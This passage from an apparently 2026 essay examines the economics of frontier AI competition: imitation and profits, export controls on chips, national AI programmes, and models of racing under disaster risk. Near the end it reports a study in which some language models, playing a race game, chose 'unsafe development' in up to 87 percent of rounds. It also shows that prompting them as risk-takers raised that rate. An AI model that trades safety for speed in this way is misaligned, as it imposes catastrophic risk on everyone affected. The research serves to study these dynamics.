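Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $6 billion to develop and stays on sale for a year. It earns $1 billion a month after running costs until a competitor matches it, and $100 million a month afterwards. If the competitor catches up in four months, the model earns $4.8 billion and its developer loses $1.2 billion. If the competitor takes eight months, the developer makes a $2.4 billion profit. The developer breaks even if its lead lasts a little over five months.

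If the competitor needed only $500 million to match the model after four months, it would earn $800 million over the remaining eight months, for a profit of $300 million. Copying would then be more profitable than innovating, as in Rasmusen's example, even though there would be nothing to copy if nobody innovated.

The leading developers may do better than this, because customers do not all switch as soon as an alternative appears. Korinek and Vipra expect users' habits to help established companies, and a business that has built its software around one model needs time to test another. A developer can also protect its sales by releasing a better model before competitors catch up with the last one, but it must then keep paying for new models.

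Another defence is to limit who can use the best model. This makes distillation harder, but the developer loses sales. The OECD is more concerned that companies without access could fall behind in industries such as cybersecurity and finance if a developer gives its most capable model only to a few large partners.

### Natural monopoly or control of other assets

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply the whole market more cheaply than several. Training is a fixed cost that can be spread across many uses, since the same model can plan a holiday or find an error in code. The first companies had already secured chips and experienced engineers, so a newcomer would have to pay more for both, and developers had begun to keep their methods secret.

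They expected much stronger competition behind the frontier, where models need less computing power and companies can find suitable engineers more easily. That prediction has held up well.

Their 2024 version was more cautious about the frontier, since OpenAI had lost most of its technical lead. It compares AI developers with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which often competed at a loss for years until one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits. The comparison is imperfect because network effects are much weaker for chatbots than for social networks. Developers learn from their users' conversations, but this is not the main way they improve their models. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader from additional data if the value of that data declines quickly enough.

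Being first has not protected OpenAI's market share. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, received an estimated 69 percent of spending on generative AI. Anthropic was too small to be listed separately, but by 2026 its revenue was comparable to OpenAI's and possibly higher. This is evidence against a natural monopoly, though a market with two companies of that size is still consistent with an oligopoly.

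Azoulay and colleagues make a similar prediction for a different reason. They expect control of complementary assets to keep the market concentrated even after knowledge spreads. These assets include computing facilities, private training data, user feedback, the ability to run models for many users, safety and governance procedures, and performance benchmarks. Newcomers would mostly build applications on other companies' models, much as independent developers make apps for smartphones.

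The evidence on chips and cloud computing supports this view. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. At that rate, its data-centre sales would be around three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. These figures are for sales, not profits, and customers also use the chips for other purposes, but Nvidia earns money from selling a scarce input whichever model is ahead.

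Other evidence suggests that outsiders with enough money can still get these assets. xAI reached the frontier by spending heavily, though it also had data from X, Musk's social network. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft could use its exclusive cloud contract to severely weaken OpenAI, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra would be available on both Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

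Azoulay and colleagues also thought the best hope for open models might be a single "rogue" technology giant, such as Meta, that gave models away to weaken its competitors. Several Chinese companies now give their models away. Xiaomi and Alibaba fit the argument because they can earn money from other products that use their models. Moonshot is a start-up, but its investors include Alibaba and Tencent.

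Their account fits the industry in 2026 better than natural monopoly does, because it explains how the industry can stay concentrated when competitors copy each new model. It also gives governments less reason to expect large profits from supporting a model developer. If competition keeps model prices down while chips stay scarce, most of a subsidy for a national developer could end up with Nvidia and TSMC.

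Dependence on foreign AI gives governments a stronger motive to compete. The OECD expects countries with weaker AI industries to benefit from using foreign models but to capture little of the profit from developing them. They could also face price increases, interruptions and export controls. Open-weight models reduce these risks for software, but not for the chips needed to run it.

### If AI does the research

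Imitation keeps frontier models somewhat like commodities as long as followers progress about as quickly as the leader. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could change this. The developer with the best models would also improve them fastest, so its lead would grow unless further progress became difficult too quickly. If models could eventually improve themselves without human help, the leader could get far enough ahead to become a monopoly.

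Part of this loop already exists. In 2024 Google said that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. These are the companies' own measurements, and writing code is only part of AI research. In that same month, open-weight developers were still only about four months behind the leaders. Heavy use of AI for programming had not yet put the leaders out of reach of followers, who can also use AI to write code.

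A lead grows if the leader's better tools extend it faster than imitation erodes it. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and each year its tools add half of the lead it had at the start of the year, while imitation removes three quarters. After one year, the lead shrinks to three months. If the tools instead add as much as the whole lead, it grows to five months after one year and to about twelve months after five years.

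Faster progress could also make imitation less effective even if the lag stayed the same. If AI tripled the speed of research for every developer, a model four months behind would lack what used to be a year of progress. Customers who hardly notice a four-month lag today might then pay much more for the best model.

Automated research could also slow imitation. A developer that mainly wants its best model for research has less need to sell access to it, and without access, competitors cannot train their own models on its answers. Some knowledge would still spread through espionage, independent discovery or employees who change jobs.

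Access to chips may limit how quickly any lead grows. Researchers test most ideas by training models, so a thousand automated researchers would be of little use without computers for their experiments. A developer with a small technical lead but few chips could lose to a rival with more chips. Control of chips and data centres would then matter even more in determining who leads in models, as Azoulay and colleagues would expect.

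oiip claims that the United States and China are in a contest where only first place counts, but it also observes that open-weight models consistently close the gap within months. If that continues, a country in second place loses little in most civilian uses. First place becomes much more valuable if a lead helps the leader pull further ahead.

Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators could weaken the feedback loop by requiring developers to share research results and by giving outsiders quick access to the best tools. This would help keep the market competitive, but it would also benefit foreign developers unless the sharing were limited to domestic ones. A government that thought a compounding lead would decide national power would have a strong reason to refuse these measures.

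## What governments have done about AI, and whether industry structure explains it

If governments race hardest over industries with the fewest suppliers, their AI policies should concentrate on chips and chipmaking machines and mostly leave applications alone. Their restrictions follow this pattern, but their spending follows it less closely because much of the money goes to data centres, which any government can build if it has the funds and can get the chips.

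| Layer | Main restrictions | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan limit sales to China | China funds its own manufacturers |
| Chip manufacture | The United States limits what factories abroad can make for Chinese designers | Large subsidies in the United States, Europe, Japan and China |
| AI accelerators | The United States limits sales to China and remote use by Chinese companies | China steers buyers to domestic chips |
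| Data centres | The EU reserves its AI factories for European users | The EU, India, South Korea and the Gulf states |
| Models | China keeps out most foreign chatbots | South Korea, India and the EU, with much smaller budgets |
| Applications | Few | Programmes to spread the use of AI |

Governments mostly restrict the layers with few suppliers, partly because restrictions would not work elsewhere. The United States can deny China advanced accelerators because American companies design most of them, but it could not deny anyone translation software. We therefore can't tell from this pattern alone whether a government wants profit, security or something else.

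### American export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that fell outside the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits to cover those chips. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines in 2023.

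In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to most of the world. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, this AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Eighteen allies could buy the chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

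American policy on chips for China then changed several times within a year. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government a share of their sales there. In Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025), a White House spokesman defends the deal as a way to raise revenue and protect national security. In November the White House blocked the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* cites an estimate that the B30A would have been more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. In December Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds.

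The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs its export controls, set the conditions for chip sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers received 1 million H200s, Chinese customers could have at most 500,000. This cap fits the goal of staying ahead of China in computing power, since a government that only wanted export profits would have no reason to impose it.

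Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports congressional committee figures showing that, between December 2025 and May 2026, the department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the government's 25 percent would be about $6.6 billion. But in July an official told the committee that very few chips had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

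The fee is hard to explain as profit shifting. In the earlier model with several exporters, a country with two firms (such as Nvidia and AMD) facing one foreign rival (such as Huawei) gains nothing from a subsidy or a tax. The fee would mostly move money from the two companies' shareholders to the US Treasury.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that rented computers abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence wherever the company uses them, but this did not cover chips that Chinese companies rented from other owners.

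In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, to close this gap. Chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H200 provides about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H200s. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre starts serving Chinese customers.

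The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials feared buyers there would pass chips on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for qualifying American-owned companies in those five countries. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a licence when an American-owned competitor in Malaysia doesn't. The exemption makes sense if the worry is smuggling, but it also helps American cloud companies.

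Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would extend restrictions to more chipmaking machines, first through talks with allies and then, if necessary, by applying American controls to foreign companies such as ASML.

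### The American action plan and China's policy

The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 measures but no large subsidy. Its stated aims are faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership abroad. It recommends fewer regulations, quicker permits for data centres and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. It also encourages open-weight models, so that people abroad build on American ones. Free models could increase American influence, but a government mainly interested in rents would be unlikely to encourage companies to give them away.

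In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) reports that the US government spent an estimated $3.1 billion on AI research in 2024. That is less than 1 percent of what the five largest American technology firms invested the following year. The leading companies may want chips, electricity and freedom from regulation more than public money.

China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), partly with money from the latest phase of its chip fund, which is nearly six times as large. The difference in size matches the prediction that governments give more support to the layer of the industry with fewer suppliers, but it is weak evidence because chip factories also cost far more than most AI companies.

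China's treatment of Nvidia is more informative. The Decoder reports that officials told companies to avoid Nvidia's products and subsidised electricity for data centres, which makes less efficient Chinese chips affordable to run. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that when Trump allowed exports of the H200, Chinese regulators considered requiring companies that imported it to buy domestic accelerators too. Turning away better chips slows down Chinese model developers, so the policy makes little sense as a way to win a race in models. But it gives Huawei customers while it learns, as protection once did for Japan's memory-chip makers.

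China has supported model developers much more broadly. It has required public chatbots to register since 2023, which keeps out American ones, but regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. According to Aaronson, 17 Chinese cities promised AI start-ups vouchers for renting computers after American controls raised the cost. China seems willing to let many model developers compete while it tries to build a few strong chip companies. In August 2025 it also set a target of over 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. This policy is much closer to Ding's advice about spreading a technology than to a race for first place.

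### Europe, India, South Korea and the Gulf

| Programme | Announced | Budget | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | February 2025 | €20 billion | Train very large models, with about 100,000 chips per site |
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | Cheap computing and models for Indian languages and needs |
| South Korea's foundation-model project | 2025 | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | Reach 95 percent of the leading models' performance |
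| Saudi AI investment | March 2024 | $40 billion | Invest in AI developers at home and abroad |

The EU began by adapting its public supercomputers for AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, expected at least 13 of these "AI factories" to be running by 2026. The gigafactories, which would be much larger, are part of a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, much of it from private investors. The package of around €110 billion that France announced in February 2025 also consisted mostly of private pledges, including large ones from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield.

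India's mission rents out accelerators at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour and funds several model developers, including Sarvam. South Korea chose five teams to build models in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some about every six months until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, partly because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen and the government wanted the project to be independent of foreign models.

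The budgets suggest that neither country expects to earn large profits at the frontier. India's entire mission, which covers much more than models, has a budget of about $250 million a year. That is 5 percent of the $5 billion a year that was the lowest assumption used earlier for the cost of staying at the frontier. South Korea's target of 95 percent also makes little sense for a company trying to win the world market, since most customers could buy a better model for a similar price. It makes more sense as insurance against losing access to foreign models.

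Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have enough money to attempt more, but they still need American permission to buy chips, so US licensing policy is as much a barrier to entry for them as cost. In Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, a congressman objects that the Trump administration had just approved an estimated $1 billion worth of chips for the two countries.

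### What a country without a frontier developer can do

The simplest choice is to buy from abroad. A country that rents an American model gets the latest version without paying to develop it, and can switch if a competitor does better. Buying chips gives it more control, but it may need a licence for the next shipment. Malaysia and Singapore could import advanced chips fairly easily until the American rule of November 2026.

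Countries can also pool their money. If a frontier developer costs $20 billion a year and EU countries split that by population, the Netherlands would pay about $800 million a year. But each government will probably want some of the jobs and computers at home. Thirteen AI factories can satisfy a lot of governments, but a large training run needs many chips in one place or very fast connections between sites. The gigafactories are partly an attempt to fix this, although it is harder to decide which countries get one.

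A third choice is to specialise in one layer. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI accelerators need. Other countries would find it hard to cut off such a supplier without hurting themselves, but the supplier may not be free to use its position. ASML expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Match Act could cut some of that revenue even if the Dutch government objected.

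Adopting open-weight models is by far the cheapest option. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. But Alibaba could stop publishing new versions, and the United States could penalise the use of Chinese models. Singh reports that Chinese developers already fear an American ban. A government could reduce these risks by training engineers who can move its services from one model to another, which would probably cost less than developing its own model.

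A country could also combine these choices by running an open-weight model for confidential work, renting the best closed model for everything else, and supporting a company in a layer where the country already has an advantage. But it can't easily buy the ability to keep improving AI if every foreign supplier cuts it off.

### Do these policies hurt other countries?

Aaronson asks whether some countries are adopting "beggar thy neighbour" policies, which benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. The economist Joan Robinson used the phrase in the 1930s for policies that protected jobs at home by destroying them abroad.

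The export subsidy in Brander and Spencer's model fits the definition well because the foreign country loses more than the home country gains. Chip controls are different because they also hurt the country that imposes them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could be worth $50 billion by 2026. Aaronson cites a World Bank study that found American controls reduced innovation in both countries. If that is right, the controls make sense only if the United States cares about its position relative to China or about what China would do with the chips.

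Reserving the EU's AI factories for Europeans does less harm, because foreign start-ups miss out on a subsidy but can still rent computers elsewhere. The same is true of Chinese vouchers. Aaronson acknowledges that programmes like these can distort trade without being meant to.

She finds that most countries have not adopted nationalist AI policies, although 43 of the 68 countries sampled had an AI strategy. Counting national AI strategies would therefore greatly exaggerate how many governments are racing. The countries that have adopted nationalist policies tend to be rich and already strong in AI, and few others could match their spending. This supports the idea that high entry costs limit the number of governments in a race.

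### National champions and competition policy

A government that wants a strong company to compete abroad may be tempted to let it dominate at home. The usual argument is that one large firm can better afford research and match a foreign rival. Competition authorities worry that a dominant firm will raise prices and have less reason to improve.

The earlier Cournot model gives little support for creating a national champion. Suppose two home firms compete with one foreign firm for customers in a third country, with the same costs and demand as before. Each firm makes 30 units and earns 900, so the home country earns 1,800. If the two home firms merge, the new firm and its foreign rival each make 40 units and earn 1,600. The home country's profit falls by 200 and the foreign firm's rises by 700, because the merged firm produces less than the two home firms did together and the rival expands.

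The merger would be worthwhile if it saved more than 200 in fixed costs. This is plausible in AI because two merged developers could train one frontier model instead of two. But they would lose the chance that one of them finds a better method, and domestic customers would have one fewer supplier.

The European Commission faced this choice in 2019 over the train manufacturers Siemens and Alstom. France and Germany wanted a merger to create a European champion that could compete with CRRC, a much larger Chinese company. The Commission blocked the merger because it expected the deal to reduce competition and raise prices for European railways.

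Aaronson worries that export restrictions will leave countries with AI oligopolies or monopolies that become complacent. China has sometimes been willing to weaken its own leading companies, and in 2021 it fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. The American action plan, by contrast, calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations to make sure they do not overly burden AI innovation.

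South Korea is trying to get some of the benefits of both by having several companies compete for public support before the government commits to two of them. A contest like this works best if the losers can stay in business and challenge the winners later.

### Lobbying

Political influence could produce much the same pattern as the economic argument predicts, because concentrated industries are easier to organise. In their 1989 article *Between Free Trade and Protectionism*, Helen Milner and David Yoffie studied American semiconductors, aircraft, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. They argued that firms with large economies of scale need foreign markets, so when foreign governments subsidise or protect rivals, these firms ask their own government to close the home market unless the foreign one opens. An industry presses this demand more effectively when its firms agree. On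 this account, industry structure affects policy through what firms ask for rather than through a government's calculation of national profit.

AI Now argues that talk of a race with China brings American AI companies public support and protects them from regulation. Companies and their allies used it to oppose a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. AI Now also describes Nvidia's promotion of "sovereign AI" as a way to find customers beyond the large cloud companies. This could help explain why governments with no large AI companies of their own spend so much on data centres.

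Lobbying explains American export controls less well. In 2025 Nvidia helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones in buying chips. Eastland quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, as saying that the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. But Nvidia did not prevent the original controls in 2022 or the new rule in 2026. Its interests also conflict with those of other large firms. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act because they would have been among the customers given priority.

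Researchers could separate lobbying from the economic argument by comparing equally concentrated industries that differ in how much they lobby. They could also check whether governments began supporting an industry before or after its firms asked for help. If countries with no domestic firms in an industry try as hard to enter it as countries that have them, lobbying by domestic producers can't be the main cause of government support.

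### Prestige and the language of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race is risky even if nobody is yet racing, because it can create fear, discourage cooperation and persuade governments that they need to hurry. If such talk explains policy, a government could support AI because its rivals do, without working out what it would gain.

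Some evidence supports this. France announced its €110 billion at an international summit it was hosting, where a large number was bound to attract attention. In November 2026 American officials described ordinary controls on chips and servers as protecting "super intelligence" technology. But race language doesn't determine which policy a government chooses. Huang said China would win the AI race while arguing against export controls, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has used the race to argue for them.

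A government that cares mostly about prestige would probably prefer projects that people notice, such as a national chatbot, over useful but dull ones, such as training public servants to use a foreign chatbot. It would probably also keep paying for a national model after equally good open-weight models became available, whereas a government looking for profit would probably stop. South Korea's decision to drop Naver for using a Chinese component could reflect a desire for prestige, but fear of dependence would explain it equally well.

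### Military value

American law makes military value the official reason for many export controls. Fox News describes a letter in which members of Congress quote a 2018 law whose stated policy is to restrict exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. They also say that the Justice Department had called H200-class chips integral to modern military uses.

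The approvals do not fit this explanation very well. According to Outlook India, the department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four were on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly linked to China's military, and together they accounted for 31 percent of the total. The administration may have thought the list was too broad or that the H200 was old enough to sell safely. It may also have wanted to slow Huawei, as Tom's Hardware suggests, which would be a security motive as well as a commercial one.

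The best test of whether industry structure explains government policy would be a technology with military value and many suppliers, and open-weight models are fairly close to that. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama for intelligence work, but the United States did not stop companies from publishing such models. Even a government worried about military use might allow them, though, because Chinese developers also publish good models and a ban would achieve little.

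An American ban on Chinese open-weight models would reveal more about the government's motives, because it would not deprive China's military of any computing power or software. A ban limited to government offices, power grids and other sensitive systems would suggest fear of sabotage or spying. A ban on use by every American business, including those that run the models on their own computers for harmless tasks, would more likely be meant to protect the sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

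## What the number of competitors does to caution and to agreements

A government that pays for a national champion adds a competitor to the world market. The extra rival could make every firm hurry, or make each firm less hopeful of winning and so less willing to spend. Economists first studied this question for ordinary research, where the worst outcome is wasted money.

### Whether more rivals mean more effort

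Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a 1980 reformulation by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde model firms trying to make the same discovery, with a prize for whoever makes it first. Spending more raises a firm's chance of success in any given year, with diminishing returns. As the number of rivals grows, each firm invests less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's.

The results differ because the firms pay at different times. In Loury's model, firms pay for the whole project at the start, as if building a laboratory, and lose the money if a rival wins the next month. Another rival makes that loss more likely, so each firm commits less. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay year by year until somebody wins. Going slowly saves a firm money now, but with many rivals the race will probably end before the firm can use what it saved.

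Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth $800 million and that spending $100 million gives a firm about a 31 percent chance of success within a year. Quadrupling the spending doubles the rate at which success arrives. Ignoring interest, the two models give these results:

| Firms | Spending per firm, all paid at the start | Average time to discovery | Spending per firm per year, paid as it goes | Average time to discovery |
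|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 million | 16 months | $100 million | 16 months |
| 4 | $75 million | 9 months | $165 million | 6 months |
| 10 | $36 million | 5 months | $202 million | 2 months |

In both models, the discovery comes sooner when there are more firms. Even in Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends less over the whole race as rivals multiply (about $38 million with ten firms, compared with $133 million with two), because the race ends so much sooner.

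AI developers pay some costs up front, such as building a data centre, and others as they go, such as paying researchers and renting extra chips. A company that loses the race can still rent out its data centre's computers. I therefore do not expect either model to predict how much an AI company spends when another one enters, but both suggest that the industry as a whole would move faster.

### Racing with a risk of disaster

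In these models, moving faster is a benefit because the discovery does no harm. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility that the winner's AI causes a disaster.

In their model, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does. Here e is enmity, which is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. A disaster gives every team 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster harms them all equally.

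Suppose everyone knows that the best team has a capability of 0.8 and the next best has 0.6. If the leader chose a high level of safety, the runner-up could win by choosing a level just over 0.2 lower. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety until the runner-up would rather lose than take the risk needed to win, which happens when the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity. With enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent, while with enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and the chance is 60 percent.

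Averaging over all possible capabilities, with μ equal to 1, gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | Enmity 1, everyone knows every team's | Enmity 0.5, nobody knows | Enmity 0.5, everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every column, mostly because the gap between the best two teams shrinks. But this does not always hold. If enmity is only 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 39.4 to 37.5 percent. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions.

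Disaster is also less likely when teams' skills vary more widely, because a team that is far ahead doesn't need to take risks to stay there. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, five teams with full information and enmity of 1 would have a 45 percent chance of disaster, compared with 83 percent in the table.

*Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising its finding that information can increase risk. Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same moderate level of safety, but teams that know where they stand cut safety almost to zero when the race is close. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ai race*, risk is higher when teams know either their own capability or everyone's than when they know nothing. This complicates agreements, because governments usually want to inspect each other before they promise restraint.

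The level of enmity to assume in the model depends partly on industry structure. A firm that loses a race for a commodity-like product can still enter the market later, but losing the only profitable place in an industry is much worse. Enmity is also probably higher between an American and a Chinese developer than between two American ones. Two developers in rival countries could therefore be more dangerous than five in the same country. With full information, the table shows a 67 percent chance of disaster both for two developers with an enmity of 1 and for five with an enmity of 0.5.

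### When carelessness mainly hurts the careless

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead let most of the risk fall on the team that takes it. Their race has many rounds. In each round, N teams share a benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. Careful teams have a speed of 1 and pay a cost, c, while reckless teams have a speed of s and pay nothing. If k teams are careful, and nobody catches the others, the payoffs in each round are:

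- careful team: b / (k + s(N − k)) − c
- reckless team: s × b / (k + s(N − k))

The fastest team also wins a large final prize, but a reckless team may lose everything in a setback. With two teams and b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, each team earns 1 a round if both are careful. A reckless team earns 2.4 against a careful rival, which earns 0.6. If both are reckless, each earns 2.

Han and colleagues simulate a population in which teams tend to copy whoever earns more. When the final prize is large and the race is short, the teams are collectively better off being careful if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. With s at 1.5, that is 33 percent. But for caution to spread through the population, the chance of a setback has to exceed

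1 − 1 / [s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)].

This threshold is 78 percent for two teams, 94 percent for five and 98 percent for ten. Between 33 percent and this threshold, the teams end up reckless, although they would all do better if they were all careful. Adding teams widens this range because a single reckless team can beat all the others.

Regulation helps only within that range. Below 33 percent, the teams lose more from caution than they gain. In very long races, where the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize, teams can even be too cautious, and Han and colleagues find that encouraging some risk-taking would then do more good.

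Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar ideas to a model of three frontier developers, each deciding how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, they go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent. Adding companies to the model makes each one race harder.

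Companies race because each ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others and because each wants the prize for finishing first. The contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

But Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies put half their computing into capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. We can therefore use the model to compare explanations for a race like this, but not to find out whether one is happening.

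It does suggest that fast imitation could make companies more careful. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-weight models come out later and without much of the research behind them, so their effect would be weaker.

### What experiments have found

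In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people to play a two-player version of this race online and analysed the choices of 338.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs were those in the two-team example above. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

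The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent version later. The signs of the estimates imply that players took more risks in that version, although one chart's caption states the opposite.

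The game's rules may explain the null result. In a nine-round race between two careful players, each gets 59 points on average. A player who chooses unsafe development once, against a rival who never reacts, wins the whole prize and gets 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is set at 90 percent, that one choice carries only a 10 percent chance of losing the prize. A little carelessness therefore brings a large gain at every level of risk in the experiment.

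The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had just made one. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. The estimate was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move, and it applied only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round.

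This experiment always had two players, so it didn't directly test the effect of the number of competitors. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with language models and extended it to groups of three, four and five. The table shows how often two of OpenAI's small models chose unsafe development.

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
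| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew, and the two models differed far more from each other than either did across group sizes. In the two-player game, seven models' rates ranged from 17 to 83 percent over the first five rounds, compared with 56 percent for people. Telling a model to act like a risk-taker instead of a cautious executive raised its rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

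Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small Alibaba model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. They did not run this full test on the other models, so we don't know whether those models were making strategic choices or just reacting to words like "safe".

They warn against attributing the table's results to group size alone, because the payoffs change too. The players share a benefit of 4 each round, however many of them there are. If everyone is careful, each player earns 0.33 a round in a group of three but loses 0.20 in a group of five. The extra players therefore make caution unprofitable as well as strategically risky. This effect would be smaller in a real market with free entry, where extra firms usually arrive because the market has grown enough to support them.

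Such games can show whether a proposed mechanism affects people's behavior at all. Players copied a rival's unsafe choices, which is some evidence that one careless developer could make others careless. But the games can't show how careless real developers are. They also can't show whether cutting corners makes developers faster, because the rules build in that advantage. In practice it may not, since an accident can halt a company's work. Cruise, for example, lost its California permit after its accident in 2023.

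### Liability, regulation and customers

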